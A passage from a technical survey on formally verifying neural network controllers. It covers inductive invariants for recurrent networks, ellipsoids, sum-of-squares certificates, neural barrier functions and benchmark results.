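The second unit needs slope 3 because v₂ can reach 3 at the first step. If the first unit has slope α, the bounds give v₁ ≤ α(t − 1) + 3t, which is at most αt only if α ≥ 3t. A proof for 20 steps therefore needs α = 60, which gives an upper bound of 1,200 on v₁ at step 20.

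Adding the relation m₁ + m₂ ≤ 6(t − 1) gives a much better bound. If both neurons are active, v₁ + v₂ = 2m₂, which is at most 6(t − 1). Otherwise, the sum grows by at most 3. This relation and m₂ ≤ 3(t − 1) are therefore inductive together. Their slopes are the same for every sequence length, and the added relation limits v₁ to 120 at step 20. The lack of such relations may be one reason RnnVerify did so poorly on the network with a single layer of eight units.

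### Richer sets of hidden states

Polyhedra can express such relations. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues study networks trained on decision tasks that psychologists give to people and animals. According to Jacoby and colleagues, the method computes polytopes as invariants for the network's layers by enlarging sets until they stop growing.

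Later work also puts recurrent networks in control loops, where an invariant has to cover the hidden state and the environment together. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, gave the first sound algorithm for proving properties of such agents over unlimited time. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend this work to several agents and more kinds of properties. Instead of fitting lines, they search for an invariant in two ways:

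- Starting from the initial states, they compute successors until a new set adds nothing, as Bacci and colleagues do with template polyhedra.
- Starting from all possible states, they compute which states can still occur after one step, two steps and so on, until only safe states remain. If the initial states also lead only to safe states up to that point, the system is safe forever.

The unit that keeps half of its stored value shows why both searches are useful. Suppose m always lies between 0 and 100, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 7. Starting from m = 0, the upper bound goes 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, so every set contains new values and the forward search never stops. Starting from the whole range, the upper bound is 53 after one step, 29.5 after two and 6.73 after seven. Since m stays below 6 during the first seven steps from m = 0, it never exceeds 7.

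These searches can use boxes, but the boxes may grow even when the true values don't. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one memory unit z:

next z = ReLU(z + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)).

The subtracted term is never smaller than the added one, so z stays at 0. Interval bounds treat the two terms as independent and give upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. A mixed-integer linear program that keeps track of the inputs finds the true value. Hosseini and colleagues try bound propagation first and use the program when the bounds are too loose. They also use the bounds to identify neurons whose inputs never change sign, which simplifies the program.

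They tested the invariant search on the cart-pole task, with piecewise linear functions in place of the sines and cosines. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved each of four limits on the pole's angle in 5 to 12 seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, they proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds. The search timed out on two looser limits, even though the strictest limit implies them.

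A separate experiment, on a simulated moon lander, compares the cost of checking a fixed number of steps. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the property limits the lander's angle to π/30 at the final step. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 10,000:

| Steps | RNSVerify | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
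| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | time limit | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The newer methods are much faster than unrolling, but their programs still get larger with every step. An invariant search that needs many steps has the same problem, and Hosseini and colleagues stopped after nine steps in the cart experiment.

### Fixed horizons and probabilities

Other recent work mostly computes reachable sets for a limited number of steps. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends the NNV tool's star sets to long short-term memory networks, which use gates to control what they store. Jacoby and colleagues had left such networks to future work.

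*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) represents the reachable states exactly as hybrid zonotopes, which preserve relations between units. Only neurons whose input can have either sign need a binary variable. In a test with two carts connected by springs, one recurrent network with 4 memory units models the carts and another with 8 controls them. The number of binary variables grew from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5, the last step computed. The user can cap this number to keep the sets manageable over longer runs. The method then encloses the remaining neurons' graphs in triangles, starting with those where the triangle is smallest, which makes the computed sets larger than the true ones.

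Zhang and Xu consider invariants more scalable than unrolling but note that accumulated errors can leave the result inconclusive. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) similarly object that precise invariants are hard to find and that boxes include combinations of stored values that no real history produces. They conclude that worst-case proofs are the wrong goal for recurrent reinforcement learning policies.

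They instead estimate what fraction of realistic hidden states lead to an undesired action for a given observation. They run the policy to collect hidden states and train a classifier to recognize realistic ones. They then sample hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to the undesired action. Statistical bounds determine how many samples they need for a chosen error and confidence level. With an error of 0.01, even an estimate of zero allows undesired actions in up to 1% of the space of hidden states. An inductive invariant would rule out these actions entirely, but the published proofs over unlimited time for recurrent policies cover only small networks.

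## Ellipsoids and polynomial inequalities

Boxes, polyhedra and linear bounds all have flat sides, and some systems need many of them. Level sets, given by a condition V(x) ≤ c, can have curved boundaries and may be much shorter to describe. If V is the quadratic function

V(x) = (x − x₀)ᵀ P (x − x₀),

where the symmetric matrix P makes V positive everywhere except at x₀, the level set is an ellipsoid centred at x₀. For n state variables, P has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, which is 3 in the plane and 21 in six dimensions. Polynomials of higher degree can describe more shapes but have more coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 in two variables and 210 in six.

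### One inequality instead of eight

For the rotating system, each step multiplies x² + y² by 0.8² = 0.64, so a step from inside the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 stays inside it. The disc contains Init, where x² + y² is at most 0.32, and lies within Safe. It works for any rotation angle and any shrinking factor up to 1, while the inductive octagon needs eight linear inequalities and relies on the rotation being 45 degrees.

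Ellipses can also handle the digital filter for which Miné and colleagues found a union of 181 boxes. Its steps are s₀′ = 1.5s₀ − 0.7s₁ + w and s₁′ = s₀, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. Let

V = s₀² − 1.5s₀s₁ + 0.7s₁².

Without the disturbance w, each step multiplies V by exactly 0.7, and so √V by about 0.837. The disturbance adds at most 0.1 to √V. If V ≤ 0.4, then √V is at most 0.633, and after the next step it is at most 0.53 + 0.1 = 0.63. The ellipse V ≤ 0.4 is therefore inductive. Inside it, both stored values stay below 1.71, which is within the required limit of 4.

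When Init and Safe are boxes, it is simple to check that an ellipsoid contains Init and lies within Safe. Since V is convex, the ellipsoid contains Init if it contains Init's corners. The ellipsoid extends √(c · (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) either side of its centre along the i-th axis, and it lies within Safe if this range is within Safe's bounds on every axis.

### Quadratic inequalities for neurons

These calculations work because the systems are linear. A network adds activations, which are not. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each activation with a quadratic inequality that it satisfies. Suppose a neuron has input v and output w = tanh(v), a smooth activation between −1 and 1. The point (v, w) lies between the lines w = αv and w = v, so

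(w − αv)(v − w) ≥ 0.

With α = 0 this holds for every input. If |v| is at most 2, it also holds with α = 0.48, which gives a tighter bound.

A system with one neuron shows how this proves inductiveness. Let x′ = 1.2x − 0.5w with w = tanh(x), and let V = x². Multiplying out gives

V(x′) − V(x) + (w − 0.48x)(x − w) = −0.04x² + 0.28xw − 0.75w².

The right-hand side is negative unless x and w are both zero. For |x| ≤ 2, the product on the left is at least zero, so V(x′) < V(x) for every x other than 0, and the set |x| ≤ 2 is inductive. The last step uses only the inequality, not the fact that w is tanh(x). With α = 0 the proof would fail, because w = 0 would satisfy the inequality, and then x′ = 1.2x.

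For a whole network, Yin and colleagues add one such product per neuron, each with its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and require the total to be negative for all states and neuron outputs except zero. This is a condition on a matrix whose entries depend linearly on P and the multipliers. A semidefinite program, which optimizes a linear objective under such conditions, can therefore find the ellipsoid and the multipliers together, without being given a candidate. Further conditions keep the ellipsoid inside the region where the neuron inequalities hold.

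The user chooses a bound on the size of the neurons' inputs. A larger bound leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the inequalities, so the paper suggests trying several bounds.

The method can also cover a nonlinear environment. In one example, a network with two layers of 32 neurons balances a pendulum, whose equation contains sin θ. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), the error θ − sin θ lies between 0 and 0.087θ, so the method can bound it in the same way as a neuron.

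The other example is a car driving at 28 metres per second on a straight road. Its four state variables are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The network again has two layers of 32 neurons, and the proof allows for an error of up to 10% in the steering. Yin and colleagues computed one ellipsoid with the inequalities above and another with additional inequalities that compare each neuron at consecutive steps. The additional inequalities raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the second ellipsoid is about 1.9 times as large. The additional inequalities also add one dimension to P for each of the 64 neurons, which makes the program slower to solve.

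### What the inequalities lose

Many other functions also satisfy the inequality for a neuron. For example, the identity function w = v satisfies the inequality for ReLU, where α is 0. A proof that uses only these inequalities must therefore also hold for the network with every ReLU replaced by the identity.

This makes the method fail on the rotating system. Its network computes x − y as ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x). If the identity replaces ReLU, this becomes 2(x − y), and each step multiplies distances by 1.6 instead of 0.8. No ellipsoid is inductive for the system with the identity, so the semidefinite program has no solution, even though the disc is inductive for the original system. Restricting the inputs to a small range around zero does not help, because ReLU still has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it. The inequalities between consecutive steps also hold for the identity, so they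 do not help either.

*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) accepts a similar loss of precision in order to design controllers with matrix inequalities. Its constraints compare an activation at two inputs.

### Sums of squares

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, describe ReLU exactly. The output w equals ReLU(v) if and only if

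w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0.

They then search for a polynomial V that decreases whenever these conditions hold. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, they write it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. A semidefinite program can find such a representation if one exists, but some nonnegative polynomials have none.

For the rotating system, we can write down a certificate of this kind by hand. Let z₁ = x − y and z₂ = x + y, let w₁, …, w₄ be the outputs of the four neurons, and let d₁ = w₁ − w₂ and d₂ = w₃ − w₄. Using the equation w(w − v) = 0 for each neuron, we get

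x² + y² − x′² − y′² = 0.18(z₁² + z₂²) + 0.32((z₁ − d₁)² + (z₂ − d₂)²) + 1.28(w₁w₂ + w₃w₄).

The squares are nonnegative, and so are the products, because ReLU outputs are at least zero. Therefore x² + y² never increases. The identity function is no longer an obstacle because it does not satisfy w ≥ 0.

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested their method on an oscillator with a cubic term, controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of two neurons each. Using a polynomial V of degree 4, they proved that every trajectory converges to the resting point. When they linearized the oscillator and bounded the cubic term by a sector, they could prove convergence only within a circle of radius 0.2. The oscillator also settles without a controller, so this is an easy case.

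The attempt to prove the same result in discrete time failed because the program became too large. Substituting the cubic dynamics into V gives a polynomial of degree 12, whereas the rate of change of V in continuous time has degree 6.

Large networks cause a similar problem, since each neuron adds a variable. To write a polynomial of degree 4 as a sum of squares, the program needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to 2. The matrix has 28 rows for 2 state variables and 4 neurons, and 2,415 rows for 4 state variables and 64 neurons.

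### Proving a simpler program

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this growth by leaving the network out of the proof. They fit a simple program to the network's actions and prove the program safe instead. In their pendulum example, the program computes the force from the angle η and the angular velocity ω:

−12.05η − 5.87ω.

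To prove it safe, they search for a barrier certificate, a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

- E(s) ≤ 0 at every initial state s.
- E(s) > 0 at every unsafe state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the system moves from s to s′.

The set E ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. The third condition is stricter than necessary, because it also restricts steps that start outside the set. This stricter form is linear in E, so sum-of-squares programming can find E's coefficients. For the pendulum, E has degree 4. If the search fails, Zhu and colleagues try a smaller set of initial states and later combine several programs, each with its own invariant.

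The proof does not cover the network, which may act differently from the program. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a shield, a safety filter that substitutes the program's action whenever the network's action would take the system out of the invariant. With the shield, the invariant is inductive for the combined system.

They trained the network for a pendulum that may lean up to 90 degrees, and then lowered the limits on the angle and angular velocity to 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second. In 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times with the network alone and never with the shield, which replaced only 414 of the 5 million actions. The guarantee applies to a discrete-time polynomial model that approximates the pendulum's real equations.

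A shield must run alongside the network for as long as the system operates. A regulator who wants to know whether the network is safe without the shield needs a proof about the network itself.

### Polynomial invariants as network queries

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so a user can't give them a polynomial invariant directly. α,β-CROWN can compute a polynomial as part of its computation graph, but it may have to split the state space near the invariant's boundary very finely.

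Cruise control shows why a polynomial is useful. Bacci and colleagues needed hundreds of polyhedra for their version, because their template had no direction that combined distance and speed. Let p be the distance to the car in front and v its rate of change, which is negative while the rear car is catching up. If full braking raises v at rate B, the rear car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop catching up. This suggests the candidate

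2Bp > v².

After T seconds of full braking, the distance is p + vT + BT²/2 and its rate of change is v + BT. Substituting these values leaves 2Bp − v² unchanged, so the state never leaves the set under full braking.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from invariants like this one. (The paper uses ≥ instead of > and adds p > 0, but if 2Bp = v² while the rear car is catching up, full braking ends with the cars touching.) A user first proves that a control envelope, which states the actions allowed in each state, keeps the system inside the invariant. The proof is in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking. It allows other accelerations if enough room to brake will remain at the next decision and the cars do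 not collide before then.

It remains to show that the network always chooses an allowed action when the state is in the invariant. This query contains one copy of the network and no differential equations, and the envelope's proof remains valid if someone retrains the network. The query does contain polynomials, which the tool N³V handles in four steps:

1. Enclose each polynomial constraint between piecewise linear bounds.
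2. Divide the inputs into regions according to which linear constraints hold, and collect the unsafe outputs for each region into one query.
3. Give these queries to nnenum, an existing verifier, which returns all regions with possible counterexamples. On each of these, the ReLU network is affine.
4. Substitute the affine map into the original polynomials and let an SMT solver check whether the region contains a real counterexample.

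Step 4 removes the false alarms from step 1. The SMT solver has to handle only the network's few inputs, not its neurons. Teuber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct answer for every piecewise linear network if the solver has enough time.

They trained two cruise controllers, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four such layers. With the basic approximation, analysing them took 47 and 87 seconds. The larger network output unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that some of these actions lead to crashes. After more training that often started in the unsafe regions, the tool proved this network safe in 124 seconds, except when the cars are almost touching, which an emergency brake can handle.

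For comparison, four reachability tools were run on 0.009% of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove those states safe for 0.1 seconds, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR proved nothing. Six general-purpose solvers also failed to decide the full query for either version of the larger network.

The largest case study is a set of networks that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 neurons. The invariant and the envelope come from earlier work on the same kind of system. Teuber and colleagues considered only situations in which the other aircraft flies level, and there is a separate network for each previous instruction:

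| Previous instruction | Result | Total time | Time to first counterexample | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
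| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network's instruction to the pilot changes from climbing to descending, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed step 4, because the linear bounds alone produced false counterexamples. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", so "safe" here covers only the other instructions.

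In a third study, an airship controller completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but the verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. These actions become dangerous only after particular sequences of wind gusts that almost never occurred in the simulations.

### Joining the proofs in a theorem prover

In these studies, one tool proves the envelope safe and another checks the network. Daggitt and colleagues object that only an argument on paper connects the two results, so a mismatch between the two specifications could go unnoticed. They use an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. The user writes the condition on the network once, in a language called Vehicle. Vehicle translates it into queries for a network verifier and into definitions for the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL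 and Imandra.

For the car in a crosswind, the condition concerns the latest sensor reading s′ and the previous one s. If both are between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's change of velocity c must satisfy

|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

This is a linear query about a network with two inputs. To see why it is enough, let q be the car's next position if the wind does not change. At each step, the controller's term −2s′ + s cancels the car's current position and motion, leaving only errors. The sensor contributes at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the network less than 1.25, so |q| < 2. The wind can then shift the car by at most 1, so its position stays between −3 and 3. Sensor readings therefore stay between −3.25 and 3.25, and the condition on the network applies again at the next step.

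The invariant in this argument is a polyhedron over position, velocity, wind and sensor reading. A theorem prover does not require invariants to have a particular form, so a user could instead choose a set defined by polynomial inequalities, or any other set that can be described mathematically. However, a person has to find the invariant and write the proof.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe for unlimited time in all four provers. In Rocq, they also proved a medical device safe in continuous time. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that covers a continuous system with a neural controller for unlimited time. Their argument for the device also applies to other systems in which the safety property follows from exponential decay.

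### A box in bent coordinates

Song and colleagues represent curved invariants without polynomials. Each invariant is a box in the coordinates z = T(x), where T is an invertible neural network, so it is a curved set in the original coordinates x.

For the rotating system, we can choose T by hand. Let r be a point's distance from the origin and m the larger of |x| and |y|. Multiplying every point other than the origin by r/m stretches the disc into a square. Each step maps the disc of radius 1 onto the disc of radius 0.8, so in the new coordinates it maps the square of half-width 1 onto the square of half-width 0.8. The larger square is therefore an inductive box in the new coordinates, although the system has none in its original coordinates.

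In general, Song and colleagues fix the cube |zᵢ| ≤ 1 and train T until the cube appears to be inductive. The training objective penalizes points of the cube that leave a slightly smaller cube within three steps. It weights some points more heavily: those on the boundary, those found by searching for the worst violation, and boundary points with earlier violations. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the combined map that undoes T, runs one step of the system and applies T again. If this map sends every point of the cube back into the cube, the curved set is inductive.

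This check does not cover Init or Safe, but if both are boxes, ordinary queries are enough to check them. T must map Init into the cube, and the inverse of T must map the cube into Safe.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 45 trained controllers, with 128 neurons each for the pendulum and cart-pole and 24 for a planar aircraft. The preferred volume in the table is that of a box chosen by experts before training:

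| System | State variables | Controllers with a proved set | Median volume | Preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 1.307 | 1.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0.346 | 0.896 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.012 | 51.2 |

The comparison method, which normally trains a controller and its invariant together, found no invariant for any of the 45 controllers when they were held fixed. It was slower on all 40 pendulum and cart-pole controllers. It was faster on the aircraft, partly because it failed quickly.

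The aircraft sets are very small. Their median extent ranges from 0.3 to 2.4 depending on the axis, so the smallest box around a typical set has a volume of about 4. The set fills about 0.3% of that box, whereas a ball fills 8% of its smallest box. Song and colleagues suspect that the aircraft's nonlinear motion is the cause. They do not know how large an invariant set these controllers allow, so it is unclear whether better training could find much larger ones.

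## Invariants defined by a second neural network

Song and colleagues train a network that changes the coordinates, and their invariant is still a box in the new coordinates. More commonly, a second network B describes the set itself. B maps each state x to a number, and the candidate invariant is the set of states where B(x) ≤ 0. Control engineers call B a neural barrier function.

### Conditions in discrete time

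A neural barrier function must meet the same first two conditions as the polynomial certificates of Zhu and colleagues: B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state and B(x) > 0 at every unsafe one. The third condition can be weaker than theirs, because gradient descent does not need a condition that is linear in B:

If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every successor x′ of x.

The level set is then an inductive invariant.

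A Lyapunov function V can prove convergence as well as safety. It is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. Suppose that, for some κ between 0 and 1, V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ, where x′ is the next state. Then every level set V(x) ≤ c with c ≤ ρ is inductive, whereas a barrier function only has to make one level set inductive. Every state in these sets also converges to the resting point, so the sets lie in its region of attraction.

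Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network to approximate one particular function. Suppose a state x is safe if h(x) ≤ 0. Their value function V(x) is the largest value that h takes along the whole trajectory from x. The set V(x) ≤ 0 then contains exactly the states from which the system stays safe forever, so it is the largest inductive invariant inside Safe. For the rotating system, h(x, y) is the larger of |x| and |y|, minus 1, and

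V(x, y) = max(|x|, |y|, 0.5657|x − y|, 0.5657|x + y|) − 1.

Its level set V ≤ 0 is the octagon behind the two-step induction proof.

The value function satisfies V(x) = max(h(x), V(x′)), but training on this equation may not converge. Yang and colleagues therefore use

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ · max(h(x), V(x′)),

with γ slightly below 1. The solution of this equation can be too optimistic. At the state (0.9, 0.9) of the rotating system, h is −0.1, and the successor (0, 1.0183) is unsafe with value 0.0183. With γ = 0.8, the equation gives V = 0.2 · (−0.1) + 0.8 · 0.0183 ≈ −0.005, so the level set includes a state that becomes unsafe in one step. Even perfect training would therefore give only a candidate that still needs checking.

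### Conditions in continuous time

In continuous time, the third condition becomes

Ḃ(x) ≤ −αB(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0,

which is Samanipour and Poonawala's condition on h with the sign reversed, except that it applies only inside the set and allows equality. If B starts at −1, it can rise towards zero, but it stays at or below −e^(−αt) and never gets there. It would not be enough to require Ḃ ≤ 0 only where B = 0. If x grows at speed 1 and B(x) = x³, then Ḃ = 3x² is zero at the boundary x = 0, yet the system crosses it.

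To check the condition with α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues choose a box that contains the whole level set and prove that every state in it satisfies

B(x) > 0 or Ḃ(x) + αB(x) ≤ 0.

Computing Ḃ requires the gradient of B. The tool adds nodes to the computation graph that compute this gradient by the chain rule, and then bounds them like any other nodes.

A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) deals with this with a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners. According to Yang and colleagues, the method splits the network into its linear pieces and solves a nonlinear optimization problem for each. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ReLU networks, with an algorithm that can prove a barrier function valid or refute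 it.

If the controller is not fixed, B is called a control barrier function when every state in the set has an allowed action that satisfies the condition. The level set is then controlled invariant. If the velocity depends linearly on the action, the best action is at a corner of the set of allowed actions, so the verifier only has to compare the corners. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, explains that a particular network controller may still take the system out of the level set unless the system has a safety filter, which can find a suitable action by solving a small quadratic optimization problem at every time step.

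### Which sets a network can describe

Like the sets that Samanipour and Poonawala compute, the level set of a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, with at most one per region. The network can be a much shorter description than a list of these polyhedra. For example,

B(x) = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| − 1

needs only 2n ReLU neurons, but its level set has 2ⁿ facets. In 20 dimensions, 40 neurons replace more than a million inequalities. Reversing the sign of B gives a union of 2ⁿ half-spaces with the same 40 neurons.

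Training B by gradient descent also requires only sample states, rather than the list of regions and vertices that Samanipour and Poonawala's linear program needs. It works for smooth activations too.

One common test system has two state variables and polynomial equations. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, cite a report that methods based on matrix inequalities find no polynomial barrier function below degree 6 for this system. They proved that a tanh network is a valid barrier function for it, and that network's invariant set is larger than that of an earlier ReLU barrier function.

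### Training with counterexamples

Yang and colleagues train their network in three stages:

1. They train it on random states with the equation containing γ.
2. They search for counterexamples by following gradients from many states at once, and retrain the network on what they find.
3. When the search finds almost nothing, a mixed-integer linear program checks all states. If it finds a counterexample, they return to stage 2. If it proves that none exists, training is complete.

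This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Stage 2 saves time because the program in stage 3 finds only one counterexample per run, and a newly trained network may have many.

We can follow the cycle by hand on the rotating system with a single trainable weight s:

B(x, y) = max(|x|, |y|, s|x − y|, s|x + y|) − 1.

Suppose the first stage gives s = 0.52. For each state in the set whose successor is outside, training takes a gradient step to reduce B(x′) − B(x). In the counterexamples below, s affects only B(x), which increases with s at a rate of |x + y|. With a learning rate of 0.02, each counterexample therefore raises s by 0.02 · |x + y|.

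| Round | s | Counterexample | B there | Successor | B at the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | (0.95, 0.95) | −0.012 | (0, 1.075) | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.558 | (0.89, 0.89) | −0.007 | (0, 1.007) | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.594 | none | – | – | – |

In round 3, a verifier has to cover the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1. It can accept the piece where x and y lie between 0 and 0.8, because all successors of that piece are in the set. It can also accept the piece where both lie between 0.85 and 1, because B is positive there and the piece is outside the set. The piece with x between 0.8 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.8 needs further splitting, because it contains states both inside and outside the set, and some of those outside have unsafe successors.

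The final set is about 2% smaller than the largest inductive invariant, for which s = 0.5657. Yang and colleagues found that this shrinkage can be severe, and in some of their experiments the set became empty. An empty set contains no unsafe states and nothing can leave it, so it passes both of their checks. To counteract the shrinkage, Yang and colleagues enlarge the set backwards, as Vincent and Schwager do, by looking for safe states outside the set whose successors are inside it and training the network to include them.

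### Verifying control barrier functions

The check takes a lot of computation because it covers the entire state space and involves several functions at once. According to Yang and colleagues, checking a fairly small value network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. They note that most earlier methods for training verified networks handled fewer than four state variables, and that the six-variable examples took hours to train and gave small sets.

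Vertovec and colleagues speed up the continuous-time check by replacing every part of it with linear bounds. The gradient of B is a product of one matrix per layer, and they bound these products step by step, starting from the output. They approximate the environment's equations by linear functions with a guaranteed error bound. A branch-and-bound search then uses these bounds, and can also refute a barrier function if the bounds prove that the condition fails on some piece of the state space.

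The pieces are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), and the program always cuts the longest edge. Vertovec and colleagues prefer simplices to boxes because the barrier condition depends on several variables together, which makes cuts along a single axis less effective.

The experiments compare the method with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic. The benchmarks include several systems with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. All the networks use tanh activations.

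| Neurons per layer | Time | Pieces examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | time limit |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | time limit |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | – |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | – |

On an ordinary graphics card with 6 GB of memory, the new method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two systems dReal could solve. The last two rows have no dReal results and are probably the two tasks with a free control input, in which case the slowest task is the cart-pole. The slowest task needed three million pieces for a network no larger than the one in the first row, so the number of state variables seems to matter more here than the number of neurons.

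These results do not show whether the method is faster than the exact methods for ReLU barrier functions. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare them because they consider the comparison meaningless for tanh networks.

### The cersyve benchmark

Yang and colleagues also created cersyve, a set of nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The VNN-COMP version tests whether a trained function meets two conditions throughout a bounded state space: its level set contains no unsafe state, and no step leaves the set. The set need not contain any particular initial states. Each network file combines the trained function with the controller, the environment and the safety constraint, so a proof covers the environment as the network represents it.

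In 2026 the benchmark had 12 instances, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. Ladner and colleagues report the following results:

| Tools | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |
| n2v, SobolBox, SuperSimple | 0 | 6 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved every instance. The benchmark provides two versions of each function, one from before training with counterexamples and one from after, which probably explains the even split between counterexamples and proofs. Even simple tools found the counterexamples easily, but only seven of the 12 tools in the table proved anything.

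Yang and colleagues chose mixed-integer programming in 2024 because they expected more advanced verifiers to be slower on such small networks. The 2026 results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to avoid those verifiers. However, all the networks in the benchmark have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

### Near the resting point and at the boundary

A Lyapunov function V must decrease at every step, but V(x) and V(x′) are both zero at the resting point, so the strict inequality V(x′) < V(x) is false there. Near that point, the inequality holds by too small a margin for loose bounds to prove it. Splitting the region does not help, because one piece always contains the resting point.

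For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small set V(x) < c₁ around the resting point. They prove that V decreases in the ring c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ and that no path leaves through the edge of the box. Then no path leaves either the small set V(x) ≤ c₁ or the large set V(x) ≤ c₂, and every path in the large set enters the small one in finite time. The proof doesn't show that the state converges to the resting point. In discrete time, a proof would also have to show that no step jumps from the small set past the large one.

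A pure safety proof avoids this problem. States near the resting point usually have successors far inside the candidate, so even loose bounds can prove that the successors stay in it.

Both kinds of proof still need fine splitting near the boundary, as the disc did. Vertovec and colleagues found that their program split most finely where B or the invariance condition was close to zero. The mixed-integer program used by Yang and colleagues also cannot express strict inequalities, so it reports a counterexample if V(x) and V(x′) are both exactly zero, even though such a step stays in the set. The solver tolerates small numerical errors too, so the successors need some margin. Yang and colleagues solve both problems by training the set to be slightly smaller.

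### Training for easy verification

*Vancomycert* describes a basic tradeoff in which more expressive learned certificates are harder to verify. One way to reduce this problem is to choose, from the many networks that would work, one that is easy to verify.

Li and colleagues recommend certified training for this. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve them. The training program divides the state space into boxes and adds a penalty for each box where the bound is too loose to prove the condition, much as Harapanahalli and Coogan do for facets. If training cannot remove a box's penalty, the program splits the box. It can also add a penalty for counterexamples.

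Networks trained only with counterexamples may satisfy the condition by a tiny margin or have weights that lead to loose bounds. In either case, the verifier has to split the region it checks into many small pieces. Certified training penalizes both small margins and loose bounds. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained with counterexamples.

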